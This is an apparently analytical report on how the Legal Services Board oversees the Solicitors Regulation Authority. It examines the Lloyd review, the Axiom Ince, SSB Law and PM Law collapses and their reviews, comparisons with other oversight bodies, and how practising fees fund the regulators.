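The LSB's powers vary in severity, but it does not have to use them in order. It issued directions over one firm's collapse before it set targets, a milder measure, over another's. Its published policy is to start informally unless a problem is particularly serious or widespread. It generally reserves formal enforcement for conduct it considers unreasonable in all the circumstances.

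An oversight regulator's milder powers, such as issuing directions, work only if the profession's regulator is able to change. If that regulator lacks investigators who understand complicated accounts, directing it to investigate better will not provide them.

The LSB's strongest powers are difficult to use against a large regulator. If the LSB took over the SRA's work, it or its nominee would have to run a body much larger than the LSB itself, probably during a crisis. Cancellation also requires an order from the Lord Chancellor, and another body would have to take on the solicitors. A fine is easier to impose, but a regulator funded by practising fees has no shareholders to bear the cost. These powers are therefore probably a less credible threat to the SRA than to a body with a few hundred members, whose work another regulator could absorb.

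The LSB also cannot appoint or remove members of the SRA's board, so it can demand a plan from the board but cannot replace members it does not trust to carry it out. It cannot use a direction to tell a regulator how to handle a particular disciplinary case either.

### What timeliness and governance leave out

Richard Lloyd, a former non-executive director of the FCA, led the independent review of the LSB that the Ministry of Justice published in July 2026. He found that the LSB's assessment of regulators relied on measures such as timeliness, adherence to standards, the quality of decisions and internal governance. These are mostly proxies for the result the LSB cares about, so a regulator could meet every procedural requirement "while still failing to improve outcomes or reduce harm".

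Suppose a client reports that a firm has not paid over the proceeds of a house sale. The firm sends the regulator a plausible explanation, and the regulator closes the report within a week, which improves its timeliness figures. Its governance also looks good, because the file contains a reason and a manager's approval. If the money is missing, neither measure will reveal it, and the quick decision will count in the regulator's favour until the firm collapses.

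A regulator can have committees that review its performance and still do its work badly, and the Bar Standards Board (BSB) may be an example. In 2019 the Legal Services Board (LSB) was satisfied with the BSB on all six enforcement outcomes, and its report described monthly statistics, a log of lessons learned and several committees that reviewed performance. In 2022 the LSB gave the BSB a red rating for enforcement and called its problems "significant, longstanding". However, the BSB reorganised how it made decisions from October 2019, so its performance may have got worse after that.

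Results are hard to measure directly. Large thefts of client money are rare, so a year without one is little evidence of how well the regulator works. Lloyd also notes that it is hard to tell whether a policy caused a change in behaviour, and that the assessment gave only a limited view of the consumer's experience.

The LSB could use better proxies for consumer protection. An outside reviewer could take a random sample of reports that the SRA closed without investigation and decide them again. The LSB could also measure, for each firm that failed, the time between the first warning the SRA received and its first effective action. Neither would measure consumer protection completely, but both would be harder to improve by tidying up procedures. Deciding reports again costs more than reading a self-assessment because it requires people who can judge misconduct reports well.

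### Lloyd's criticisms and his remedy

Lloyd concluded that the LSB had "lost its way" and that its oversight had fallen short of what the government and Parliament could reasonably expect. The people he consulted generally had little confidence in how it held regulators to account. Most thought its assessment of them was too reactive, not robust enough and too concerned with process. They also thought it was too burdensome, particularly for small or specialised regulators, whose work the LSB seemed to know little about.

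An assessment based mainly on documents can easily be both too burdensome and too weak. A regulator with a handful of staff has to produce much the same kinds of evidence as the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which is a heavy load, and the Legal Services Board still doesn't see the work that the evidence describes.

Many of the people who complained about the burden work for the bodies that the LSB assesses, so it is reasonable to treat their complaints with some caution. The more serious finding does not depend on their opinions. Lloyd reported concerns that the ratings had failed to reflect how serious the SRA's weaknesses were becoming, and concluded that the LSB had identified some of them without signalling "the scale of the problem". He also found the LSB's approach to enforcement lengthy and prescriptive. Some people thought it had moved too suddenly from reassurance to its strongest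 tools, and had added a layer of reporting on work that regulators had already begun.

Lloyd also thought the LSB did too many other things. It issued policy statements on subjects such as diversity and abusive lawsuits, sometimes duplicating what regulators were already doing. It also brought regulators together to solve common problems, which requires a different relationship from judging them. He compared oversight to internal audit and recommended that the LSB clearly separate it from this collaborative work. A regulator is less likely to admit a weakness in a friendly meeting if the same people may use the admission in enforcement.

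Lloyd's main remedy for the assessment was to give regulators that were "demonstrably performing well" more freedom, with less reporting and lighter approvals, so that the LSB could spend its time where the risks were greatest. The LSB had already begun to move this way and planned to introduce a new risk-based approach during 2026/27, according to its *LSB annual report highlights stronger oversight and action to protect consumers*. Lloyd insisted that this was not lighter-touch regulation, because the LSB would have to step in earlier and more decisively when problems appeared.

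Reducing scrutiny of regulators that perform well works only if the LSB can tell which ones they are. If it had applied this approach to its 2023 ratings, the SRA would have been one of the first regulators to earn less scrutiny. Lloyd seems aware of this risk. He called for deeper expertise in supervision, better data, more direct contact with regulators, and an expert review, within a year, of whether the whole approach works. He proposed no additional money, so he expected the LSB to pay for new skills by stopping other work.

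The case for reducing the burden on small regulators is stronger, because it depends on their size rather than their past ratings. A failure at a regulator of a few hundred specialists can do much less damage than one at the SRA. IPReg, the small regulator for patent and trade mark attorneys, would benefit from the proposal and welcomed it. The LSB should still keep some independent checks on the largest regulators, whatever their ratings.

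### The replies, and the return of Clementi's question

The LSB's chair, Monisha Shah, accepted responsibility for the LSB's part in failing to protect consumers and promised a "major reset" (Legal Services Board, 2026). The LSB would separate enforcement and oversight from policy work and replace its ten-year strategy for the whole sector with a three-year strategy for the LSB itself.

On 5 November 2026 it formally accepted all the recommendations addressed to it. By then it had set up a separate oversight directorate, according to Barrister Magazine. It committed to developing a shared risk-management framework within six to nine months and to narrowing its policy work within about a year.

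The LSB had already begun to narrow its focus. At the start of October, it dropped plans to put more pressure on regulators over diversity in the profession (Rose, 2026, *LSB ditches plan to up pressure on regulators over diversity*). A diverse profession is part of one of the LSB's statutory objectives, so concentrating on consumer protection means doing less towards another goal set by Parliament.

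The Ministry of Justice also responded on 5 November and accepted every recommendation. It promised a "comprehensive review" of legal regulation, based on the principles that consumer protection must be central and that regulation must remain independent of government. But it would not fully commit to Lloyd's target of a new framework by 2029 because of the scale and complexity of the work, according to *Government backs "comprehensive review" of legal services regulation* (Rose, 2026). The ministry had begun work on three recommendations, including a shared statement of how much risk the sector should tolerate. Lloyd thought this level could not be zero, since some law firms will always fail.

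Two weeks later the House of Commons Justice Committee went further, describing the LSB as an "underpowered oversight regulator" and suggesting that a single regulator could simplify the system (Rose, 2026, *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*). Such a regulator could also focus on risky activities instead of professional titles. This would be close to Model A, which Clementi rejected in 2004.

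The Bar Council opposes a single regulator and wants to preserve the expertise of specialist bodies such as the BSB. CILEX supports fundamental reform. The Law Society agreed that the LSB should concentrate on oversight but did not commit itself on the wider review (Rose, 2026, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*). These positions partly reflect what each body stands to lose. Still, a single regulator would not remove the measurement problem, because it would have to judge its own supervision of law firms. A minister or Parliament would then have to judge the regulator with even less detailed knowledge than the LSB has.

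### Taking disciplinary decisions to court

The Professional Standards Authority also reviews regulators and publishes its findings, but unlike the LSB, it can challenge individual disciplinary decisions in court. It can examine a disciplinary panel's final decision on whether a doctor, nurse or other health professional is fit to practise. If it thinks the decision does not sufficiently protect the public, it can appeal to the High Court, or to the equivalent courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The court can quash the decision, substitute another, or send the case back. In 2004 the Court of Appeal confirmed that this power covers acquittals as well as lenient penalties.

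The Authority can use this power to correct a bad decision before it puts patients at risk. Reading the decisions also gives it direct evidence of the quality of a regulator's work, so it does not have to infer that quality from the number of committees. However, the power does not cover complaints that a regulator closes early, so the Authority sees only part of the work. The SRA closes most reports without an investigation, so a similar power for the LSB would miss most of the SRA's decisions.

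The Authority cannot impose a penalty itself; it has to persuade a judge. This weakens the objection that giving the LSB this power would threaten lawyers' independence from the state.

The Authority's general reviews have the same difficulty as the LSB's. From 2020 the Authority assessed each regulator against 18 Standards of Good Regulation. Five were general, covering matters such as transparency, and the rest dealt with guidance for professionals, education, registration and fitness to practise. It later introduced a single outcome-focused set of standards.

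For several years the Authority found that the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which regulates more than 800,000 people, met nearly all of the 18 standards, with the regular exception of the time it took to deal with fitness to practise cases. In 2023 a whistleblower raised much broader concerns, and the NMC commissioned an independent review led by the former prosecutor Nazir Afzal. In July 2024 the review described racism, bullying and failures to deal properly with risks to the public. The Authority then set up a group to oversee the NMC's improvement, and in its next assessment found the NMC failing several more standards.

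This looks a lot like what happened with the SRA. The Authority had correctly identified delays, which are easy to measure, but an insider had to reveal how bad the culture was. The Authority's power to go to court did not prevent this, because an organisation can make defensible final decisions in some cases while mishandling others and mistreating its staff.

Lloyd cited the Authority as a body with more established measurement of outcomes. For example, he said it had started to track how regulators changed their processes and guidance after it identified problems. This would be useful for showing whether regulators listen to the Authority, but it would not show whether patients are safer as a result.

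### Replacing the supervisors

The Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) began work in 2018 as part of the FCA. It checks how 22 professional bodies in law and accountancy, including the SRA, supervise their members' controls against money laundering. OPBAS can give a body directions, criticise it publicly, or recommend that the Treasury end the body's supervisory role, but it cannot impose fines. In its reports, OPBAS has found that the bodies improved their policies and procedures much more than the effectiveness of their supervision.

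In 2023 the Treasury consulted on several reforms. One would have kept the professional bodies as supervisors and given OPBAS stronger powers, and another would have reduced the number of bodies. In October 2025 the government decided instead that the FCA should directly supervise lawyers and accountants for anti-money-laundering purposes. It argued that having so many supervisors had led to inconsistent standards, and that one public body could compare risks across professions and work more easily with the police. It also wanted to simplify the system for firms.

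This was a judgement that OPBAS could not improve 22 separate bodies enough, and its experience gives this some support. It is less clear that the main problem was that the supervisors were professional bodies. Twenty-two public bodies might also have been inconsistent, and OPBAS never had the stronger powers that the government considered giving it.

In mid-2026 the government still had to provide legislation, funding and a detailed transition plan for the change, according to Solicitors Journal. The SRA will continue to authorise solicitors and regulate their conduct, so many firms will answer to both it and the FCA. A large firm with a compliance department should manage this, but a five-partner high-street firm will have less capacity for another set of fees and data requests.

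Once the FCA takes over, OPBAS will have no professional bodies left to check. The change removes a layer of oversight, which should make it clearer who is responsible when supervision fails. But it also divides the supervision of client accounts between the FCA, which will handle money laundering, and the SRA, which will still handle theft by a firm's owner. An unexplained payment may be a sign of either, so whichever regulator sees it first will have to tell the other.

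## Three law firm collapses that tested the oversight

Between October 2023 and February 2026, three law firms collapsed after the SRA received warnings about them. Each collapse led to an independent review, so the record of what the SRA knew is unusually full. The third collapse came eight months into the reforms that the LSB ordered after the first.

### Axiom Ince

Axiom Ince grew quickly by buying other law firms, making it what the SRA calls an accumulator. The SRA had intelligence about a run of purchases from September 2020 but did not assess the risk until March 2023, according to Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026), a consultancy's audit of the reforms that followed.

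SRA investigators inspected the firm in October 2022. They did not check its client account balances against bank statements or ask the bank to confirm them. They also did not know that the SRA had identified the firm as an accumulator, according to Jenner & Block's *Serious Event Review* (2026), a law firm's report mainly about PM Law.

The suspected fraud at Axiom Ince came to light in the summer of 2023. An intervention lets the SRA take over a practice's files and client money, which normally closes the practice. At a meeting on 4 August, the SRA decided to recommend intervening against three of the directors rather than the whole firm. Nobody made a record of the meeting at the time, and the SRA did not clearly tell the remaining directors what controls applied to the client account.

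The SRA closed the whole firm in October. More than £60 million of client money was missing, and 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince*. The Law Gazette reports that the compensation fund, which the profession pays for, is likely to pay out about £39 million.

Carson McDowell's review for the LSB concluded in October 2024 that the SRA "did not act adequately, effectively and efficiently". The LSB then used its power to issue directions for the first time. It required improvements in governance, risk, authorisation, client money, the oversight of mergers and the steps the SRA takes before an intervention. The SRA had to comply within 12 months, report progress every quarter and commission an external audit at the end.

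The directions came in May 2025, 19 months after the firm closed. Part of the delay arose because the law required the LSB to consult the Lord Chancellor, the Lady Chief Justice and two other bodies, and to hear from the SRA and the Law Society.

### SSB Law

SSB Law, a Sheffield firm, specialised in claims over cavity wall insulation. Its clients had insurance meant to cover legal costs if a claim failed. New Law Journal's *Super-regulator* reported that when the claimants' side dropped claims, the insurers refused to pay and the defendants sought their costs from the clients. The clients' main loss was therefore an unexpected bill, whereas at Axiom Ince money disappeared from the client account.

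Legal Futures' *SSB report* says that the SRA received more than 100 reports about SSB between January 2019 and March 2024. The SRA had received about 40 of these before it began its first forensic investigation, an on-site examination of the firm's records, in April 2023. It started a second investigation six months later and began to oversee the firm's closure. SSB went into administration in January 2024, owing its lenders more than £200 million.

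Carson McDowell also reviewed this case. Its October 2025 report found that the SRA had failed to draw together what it knew, assess the reports adequately or investigate them effectively. The SRA apologised, according to Legal Futures' *We messed up*.

In March 2026 the LSB publicly censured the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and required it to set and publish performance targets. *SRA performance targets to meet SSB Condition 3.1* includes targets to assess 90% of urgent reports within five days, finish 80% of initial assessments within two months and complete 93% of investigations within a year. The SRA planned to reach the two-month target in stages, starting at 60%, and warned that this depended on how many reports it received.

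Other targets concern the quality of decisions. When a second officer checks a sample of initial assessments, the two officers should agree at least 90% of the time. By December 2026, reviews of closed files should find that in 80% of cases staff were right to use, or not to use, their power to demand documents. These checks are more informative than the speed targets, but officers, like the nursing home inspectors, can agree and still be wrong.

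### PM Law

PM Law was a group of connected firms based in Sheffield, with 26 offices and more than 30 trading names. Between January 2023 and June 2024 it bought five legal businesses and moved their client money into accounts run by one company, PM Law Limited.

The first serious warning that Jenner & Block describe came in March 2021, when a former employee of another company in the group alleged that the company had kept client money it should have returned and had moved money between unrelated cases. The SRA took almost 21 months to refer the report to its forensic investigators. By the time one of them visited in February 2023, the company had transferred its clients to PM Law Limited.

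The investigator asked a colleague to help check PM Law Limited's figures. The colleague noted £178,774 of unreconciled items and some adjustments with no clear reason. Jenner & Block saw no evidence that anyone raised these points with the firm. In April 2023 the SRA told the former employee that it had found nothing of concern.

The SRA added PM Law Limited to its list of accumulators in January 2024. It removed the firm in July because one of the two purchases that had put it on the list was by then more than 12 months old. The SRA received eight reports about the group that month, up from about two per month earlier in the year.

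In August an SRA team studying compliance officers picked PM Law Limited at random. It rated the firm "Good" on most measures, although the group's chief executive was also the finance compliance officer and had not read the SRA's guidance on reporting breaches. The same month, SRA analysts rated the firm "High Risk". A cross-department meeting discussed the rating in September and assigned three tasks, but the firm was never on the meeting's agenda again.

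On 1 November 2024 an investigation manager asked for an urgent forensic investigation. Colleagues in other teams agreed the situation was serious. Three days later the forensic team's duty manager turned the request down without reading the attached table of cases or checking the firm's history. The duty manager thought the reports did not suggest enough risk to client money, and instead arranged the kind of routine visit the SRA used for accumulators.

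Staff who assessed later reports about the group could see a pattern. In at least one case, they decided that the report was not serious enough by itself and that the forensic investigation would deal with the pattern. But the forensic investigator was following a standard work programme and left the problem to the staff, without looking at individual reports in detail.

The investigator visited in March 2025 without knowing about the 2023 investigation. The bank confirmed the firm's balances directly, but the investigator did not closely study the statements, which showed £2 million moving from a client account to the firm's own account and then to a second client account, all on 30 December 2024. The firm said it had paid nothing up front for four of the five businesses, but the purchase agreements suggested otherwise, with prices of about £300,000 for one and £230,000 for another. An accountant's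 report that the firm supplied now appears not to have been genuine. The SRA closed the investigation in May with no concerns.

The last chance came in July 2025, when the majority owner of 3M Law, a firm in which the group had a quarter share, told the SRA that payments of over £100,000 had left the firm's business account without his knowledge and that clients' damages had gone into the wrong account. The initial assessors marked the report urgent, but the forensic team suspected a dispute between business partners and wanted more evidence. In October the team accepted the case as high risk but not urgent, and it assigned an investigator on 30 January 2026.

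The group closed a few days later. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA intervened two days after that, on 4 February. The LSB estimates that about £100 million of client money was lost at Axiom Ince and PM Law combined, which implies roughly £40 million at PM Law. An investigation is under way into what the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Jenner & Block review of PM Law pre-intervention handling* (2026) calls "a sophisticated fraud".

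### The faults that recurred

Jenner & Block's main finding was that nobody had ever put together all the information the SRA held about PM Law. Carson McDowell had said much the same about SSB. This was partly because the SRA's main database did not link the firms in a group, so a search for one firm did not bring up reports about its sister companies. The officer who handled the 3M Law report found the connection by opening a compliance officer's personal record and seeing where else that person held the post. In November 2025 the SRA introduced dashboards that made a single firm's history easier to read, but they drew on the same database and still did not link the firms in a group.

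The SRA also investigated complicated finances poorly. Investigators accepted explanations from PM Law's managers in 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 visit covered one company in a group that shared accounting staff and management. After SSB's collapse, the LSB's conditions had included closer scrutiny of financial evidence, mandatory specialist training and better use of the power to demand documents. Jenner & Block found that investigators gave inconsistent answers about what they should check when looking into the source of a firm's acquisition money. Some thought they had to make sure the money did not belong to clients, while one manager expected them to check whether the firm could afford the purchase.

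No one on the SRA's board or executive committee knew about the risks at PM Law before February 2026. The "High Risk" rating had no agreed definition, did not appear on the firm's record and led to no extra monitoring. One director told the reviewers that the SRA had no "common language" for risk. After Axiom Ince, the SRA had set up two groups to share intelligence between departments, but they soon shifted their focus from individual firms to broad themes. In summer 2025 the SRA created another group to discuss individual firms. That group never considered PM Law, possibly because the recent forensic investigation had found nothing wrong.

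The SRA itself commissioned the Jenner & Block review, which did not analyse PM Law's finances in depth. But its findings are severe, and they are based on documents and interviews with 16 SRA employees. The review also describes staff who behaved well, including the manager who asked for the urgent investigation and the officer who pursued the 3M Law report. Both saw the danger but could not get the forensic team to act quickly.

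### Sixty steps and one bank letter

The SRA responded to the Axiom Ince directions with a 60-step plan. For its audit, Berkeley Partnership interviewed nine people and reviewed more than 150 documents. It graded 48 steps as fully met, five as partly met and seven as not yet due.

| Area of the directions | Fully met | Partly met | Not yet due | What the SRA still lacked in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
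| Governance | 8 | 0 | 0 | Evidence of sharper challenge and better decisions |
| Risk | 9 | 3 | 1 | Consistent early action on the risks it identified |
| Authorisation | 7 | 0 | 2 | New rules in force |
| Client money | 10 | 1 | 2 | New rules in force and results from a supervision pilot |
| Sales and mergers | 5 | 1 | 2 | A duty on firms to give notice of acquisitions |
| Steps before intervention | 9 | 0 | 0 | Extra powers as alternatives to closing a firm |

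The total of 48 counts every step equally. In authorisation, the seven completed steps included drafting a rule on compliance officers, getting the board's permission to consult on it, holding the consultation and sending the result to the LSB. None of this protected a client, and the SRA later paused the rule. In sales and mergers, the SRA had completed five of eight steps but could still learn about an acquisition only after it had happened.

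The change to bank checks is the clearest example of how a completed step can leave the risk in place. After Axiom Ince, the SRA told investigators to confirm client account balances directly with the bank. Berkeley Partnership graded the step that included this change as fully met and said it had closed the specific gap exposed by Axiom Ince. The investigator at PM Law followed the new procedure in 2025, and the bank's figures matched the firm's.

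A bank letter shows how much money is in an account on one day. Suppose a firm owes its clients £10 million, takes £2 million out of the client account in January and puts it back before the inspection date at the end of February. The letter will be accurate but won't reveal the withdrawal. The letter also doesn't show how much the firm owes its clients. If the firm has falsified its ledger to show a debt of £8 million, an account that holds £8 million will appear to balance. The inspector has to read the statements for the whole period to catch the first trick, and check the ledger against clients' files to catch the second.

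Whether a step counts as complete also depends on who is judging. The SRA listed "Deliver proactive and integrated approach to identify and respond to risks" as completed in January 2025, but Berkeley Partnership graded it as only partly met in June 2026. The SRA chose and paid Berkeley Partnership and agreed the grading scheme with it, so the disagreement is some reassurance that the auditor used its own judgement.

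The auditor concluded that the SRA had largely done what its plan required, but that nobody could yet show that the changes worked. It recommended measuring results, for example by auditing live cases to see whether staff were acting earlier. It also suggested using the red flags that the PM Law investigator missed as a test case for the new supervision pilot. This seems a good idea. The SRA could give its newly trained investigators similar bank statements and count how many ask about the £2 million.

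### The LSB's decision in September 2026

In May 2026, before either report appeared, the Legal Services Board said it was concerned about the likelihood of further failures of the same kind. It said it would use its statutory powers to demand information about how the SRA was handling known higher-risk firms. It also asked the SRA's board to explain in person whether the board had the expertise to deliver urgent reform.

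On 3 September the LSB announced that it would keep the directions and existing targets in place, according to Solicitor News' *Legal Services Board takes further enforcement action against SRA*. It said it expected to set additional targets urgently once it had followed the statutory process. It would also require the SRA to combine its reform plans into one and commission independent checks more often. The LSB expected the new targets to make the SRA show what clients gained from the extra money it was raising through practising fees.

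New Law Journal's *SRA to face increased enforcement* (2026) reported that the Legal Services Board (LSB) had found the SRA in breach of the deadline. The LSB itself said, more carefully, that there was "not sufficient evidence" that the changes were consistently delivering better outcomes for the public. So the SRA had to prove that the reforms worked as well as complete the steps. This is the right test for the public, but it is difficult to pass within a year.

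The LSB also said it was disappointed by the leadership and accountability of the SRA's board. Anna Bradley has chaired the board through much of this period, and her term ends at the end of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law*.

The SRA accepted that it had missed opportunities. Its board said it had always known the reforms would require major changes across the organisation. Sarah Rapson, who became chief executive in November 2025, blamed a regulatory model that was "too dependent on enforcement after the event", Legal Futures reported. In April 2026 the SRA had asked the LSB to extend the deadline for the directions to August 2027.

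The dates partly support the SRA. The LSB issued its directions two weeks after the SRA closed the 2025 investigation into PM Law, so the directions could not have changed the two decisions that Jenner & Block considered most important. However, the SRA had known about some of the weaknesses since 2023, and it received the 3M Law report after the directions. Its most ambitious reform, a programme to bring its data together, is not due to finish until 2027.

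### Competing explanations

These cases give critics of outcome-focused rules only weak evidence that solicitors need stricter instructions. The rules on client money are already largely prescriptive, and either kind of rule would forbid a solicitor to take it. Jenner & Block said the SRA must close three gaps, in its data, its financial investigations and its escalation of serious concerns. A few specific duties would have helped, especially one to tell the SRA about an acquisition in advance.

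The choice between outcome-focused and prescriptive rules matters more for the SRA's instructions to its own staff. According to its training slides, there was no prescriptive list of criteria for a forensic investigation, so the decision in November 2024 depended on one manager's view of what was urgent. A short written test, such as a set number of open reports about one group, might have led to a different decision.

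But prescriptive instructions failed too. The SRA dropped PM Law Limited from its list of accumulators because of a 12-month limit, just as the number of reports about the group was rising. Staff also applied the definition of an accumulator to one company, although the definition covered whole groups. The standard work programme then gave the investigator a reason not to examine the reports that had prompted the visit. A better instruction would have fixed what triggered the visit but left the investigator free to follow up whatever they found.

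Poor supervision is the best-supported explanation, since all three reviews found that the SRA had warnings and did not use them well. How much of this was due to a lack of staff is less clear. The forensic team had 49 members when Jenner & Block did its interviews, and in July 2025 more than 20 of the team's cases were waiting for an investigator. Reports of misconduct reached a record 1,512 in June 2025, and forensic managers were spending a day a week helping to sort them.

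The response to SSB made the shortage worse. The SRA told its forensic team to give priority to firms that, like SSB, handled large numbers of consumer claims, which took up staff who could have investigated PM Law. One director understood the board's view to be that "we could not have another SSB". A regulator that reassigns its investigators in response to one scandal is more likely to miss another, unless it also assesses which firms pose the greatest risk now.

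Understaffing was only part of the problem. The duty manager said that workload had not affected the decision in November 2024, and the investigator who visited in 2025 had the bank statements but did not examine them in detail. Even the delay over 3M Law was partly a matter of priorities, because the team started on it after some other high- and medium-risk cases that had arrived later. More investigators would have shortened the queue, but they would also have needed better training and a clearer way to rank cases.

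The remaining explanation is that law firms hold too much of their clients' money. If an independent company had held the money at Axiom Ince and PM Law and released it only for approved payments, stealing it would have been much harder. Berkeley Partnership recommended that the SRA set a timetable for deciding whether firms should hold client money at all, and study whether higher-risk firms should have to use accounts managed by a third party. The SRA has said it will look at the question.

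This would reduce the harm from poor supervision more reliably than another set of internal procedures. It would also add costs, and somebody would have to supervise the companies that held the money. It would have done little for SSB's clients, whose losses came from failed claims and unpaid insurance, but it is the strongest proposed remedy for theft because it does not require the SRA to work out which firms are dishonest.

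### Why the LSB's ratings gave so little warning

The LSB's most recent assessment of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) covered June 2023 to September 2024, so it did not cover the refusal of an urgent investigation in November 2024, the poor investigation in 2025 or the delay over 3M Law. It was published in March 2025, after Carson McDowell had exposed the failures at Axiom Ince. In April 2026 the SRA was still waiting to hear when the next assessment would take place, because the LSB was reviewing its method.

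The LSB also said in the assessment that regulators had developed their frameworks for managing risk, but that it could not tell how effective these were. This meant that it could not judge the part of the SRA's work that mattered most to PM Law's clients.

Self-reporting would have failed in this case even if the SRA had been completely honest, because its leaders did not know about PM Law and so could not have warned the LSB. The quarterly progress reports had the same weakness. The report covering December 2025 to February 2026, when PM Law collapsed, described all but one of the steps in the plan as complete or on track.

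Even an outside check of a random sample of the SRA's decisions would probably have missed PM Law. In late 2024 and early 2025 the SRA received about five reports a month on the group, or 60 a year. It received 16,499 reports in total in the year to October 2025. A random sample of 200 would have included fewer than one about PM Law on average, and a single report would have looked like an isolated mistake. The LSB would do better to choose the 20 groups with the most reports and read everything the SRA holds on each. The LSB's demand in May 2026 for information about known higher-risk firms was a step in this direction, but it depends on the SRA knowing which firms those are.

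## Who pays the regulators and whether they have enough staff

To read everything the SRA holds on the 20 groups of firms with the most reports, the LSB would need staff with the time and skill. The LSB is small, reportedly with 46.5 posts budgeted for 2026–27. Lawyers pay for both the LSB and the SRA, so they have a reason to care how large either becomes.

### How the money moves

Solicitors and law firms pay practising fees every autumn. *Application made by the Law Society and the Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026) puts the total for 2026–27 at £178.1 million, up from £148.4 million. Individuals pay 40% of this, mostly at a flat rate, and firms pay the rest according to their turnover. The fee for each solicitor rises from £326 to £382. If this fee is split in the same proportions as the total, about £239 goes to the SRA, £82 to the Law Society, £41 to the Legal Ombudsman, which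 handles clients' complaints about service, £12 to the LSB, and £8 to the disciplinary tribunal and OPBAS.

Solicitors also contribute to the compensation fund. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Fee policy 2026/27* sets this contribution at £170, subject to the LSB's approval. It was £70 the year before, according to Legal Futures' *SRA and Law Society to collect £224m from solicitors*. Together, the two charges rise 39%, from £396 to £552.

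The SRA's board alone decides how much the SRA needs. The Law Society's council then approves the total, and the two bodies apply jointly to the LSB. The LSB pays for its work through a compulsory levy on the regulators, which recover it from lawyers. The Lord Chancellor must first agree the LSB's budget.

| Step | What it protects | Where pressure can come in |
|---|---|---|
| The SRA's board decides what the SRA needs | The SRA, from control by the Law Society | Solicitors and firms can object when the SRA consults on its budget |
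| The LSB approves practising fees | Lawyers, from excessive fees and from spending on purposes the law does not permit | The profession can urge the LSB to refuse money that the SRA needs |
| The regulators pay the LSB's levy | The LSB, from having to rely on the goodwill of the bodies it checks | Regulators and lawyers can oppose increases in the LSB's budget |
| The Lord Chancellor agrees the LSB's budget | Lawyers, from an overseer that sets its own income | A minister could keep an inconvenient overseer short of money, or give in to lobbying |

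Solicitors' share of the levy is £5.52 million, roughly 95% of the LSB's budget, so the LSB gets nearly all its money through the SRA, the regulator it has criticised most. The SRA can't cut the levy in retaliation, but those who pay it can still influence its size. For 2025–26, while deciding what to do about Axiom Ince, the LSB proposed a 14% budget increase that included three extra staff. Several of the 12 respondents strongly opposed the increase, and the LSB reduced it to 11%, according to Legal Futures' *LSB shaves budget demand but lawyers still face 11% rise*. The reduction was small, and some of the savings may have been sensible.

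The LSB's power to approve fees is also weaker than it looks. The LSB took a month to decide the solicitors' application in both 2024 and 2025 (Legal Services Board's *2026, 2025 and 2024 Practising Fee Applications*). In 2026 the two bodies applied on 27 July and needed an answer by mid-September to start collecting fees on 1 October. If the LSB had refused, they would have tried to fix the application and, if time ran out, asked for an interim fee. In practice, the LSB has more influence through the conditions and criticism it attaches to its approvals. When it approved an earlier fee of £278, it complained that the two bodies had not properly explained how they considered solicitors' views (Legal Futures' *Law Society "must show it listens to solicitors" about cost of practising*).

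Some of the people Lloyd consulted thought the Ministry of Justice did not scrutinise the LSB's budget hard enough, while the LSB thought some of the ministry's approval processes were too heavy for such a small body. Both could be right if the ministry checks individual decisions closely but rarely examines what the budget achieves as a whole.

The health and social care regulators also pay for their oversight by the Professional Standards Authority. They took over this cost from the government in 2015 and pay fees based on how many professionals they register. The Privy Council, a formal body through which ministers act, sets those fees after consultation. Unlike the LSB, the Authority does not approve the fees that doctors and nurses pay to their regulators, so it cannot use that approval to demand improvements.

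### What £29 per lawyer shows

The Legal Services Board (LSB) based its 2025–26 levy on forecast spending of £5.715 million, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). This is about £29 for each of the 197,000 lawyers it indirectly oversees. The LSB's own figure is £27.88, because it subtracts £52,000 left over from the previous year and appears to count about 203,000 people. Its equivalent figure peaked at over £34 in 2009–10.

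The LSB's levy makes up about 3% of solicitors' practising fees, so abolishing the LSB would barely reduce them.

But the cost per lawyer does not show whether the LSB has enough money, because an oversight regulator's work depends mostly on how many regulators it oversees and how badly they are performing. If the number of solicitors rose by 5%, the cost per lawyer would fall, but the LSB would still have to find out why the SRA missed the warnings about PM Law. It may be more useful to compare the LSB's budget with the SRA's. Excluding the cost of running the solicitors' qualifying exam, the SRA plans to spend about £126 million in 2026–27, nearly 22 times the budget of the LSB, which also has to oversee the other regulators.

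The ratio also doesn't measure value. The roughly £100 million of client money lost at Axiom Ince and PM Law would fund the LSB for more than 17 years. This comparison doesn't show whether better oversight would save money, because nobody knows how much of the loss a larger LSB would have prevented.

### Where the SRA's extra £25 million goes

The SRA's income from practising fees was £60.5 million in 2022–23, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society and SRA win approval for 11.5% jump in cost*. It will be £111.5 million in 2026–27, an increase of 84% in four years. The latest increase, of £25 million, is the largest in that period.

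| SRA budget, £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from practising fees | 86.5 | 111.5 | +25.0 |
| Staff | 60.5 | 68.6 | +8.1 |
| Property | 4.4 | 7.3 | +2.9 |
| IT | 8.3 | 9.5 | +1.3 |
| Projects | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Outsourcing | 2.7 | 0.6 | −2.1 |
| Total spending, including items not listed | 168.9 | 184.6 | +15.7 |
| Paid into reserves (or taken from them) | −5.5 | 10.3 | +15.8 |

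Most of the £25 million in new fee income will not pay for new activity. The SRA had budgeted to take £5.5 million from its reserves in 2025–26, and it plans to add £10.3 million to them in 2026–27. That change accounts for £15.8 million of the new income. About £9.2 million is left to increase spending, and the SRA expects inflation to absorb £2.5 million to £3 million of that. Other income, mainly exam fees, funds the rest of the rise in total spending, and it mostly covers the cost of the exams.

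Rebuilding the reserves is reasonable, because without them a regulator might have to cut supervision to pay for an unexpected case. The SRA expected to overspend in 2025–26 and finish with a deficit of nearly £10 million, partly because it had recruited more staff and courts had ordered it to pay other parties' legal costs. This would leave it with about £12 million in uncommitted reserves, below its minimum target of £17.7 million.

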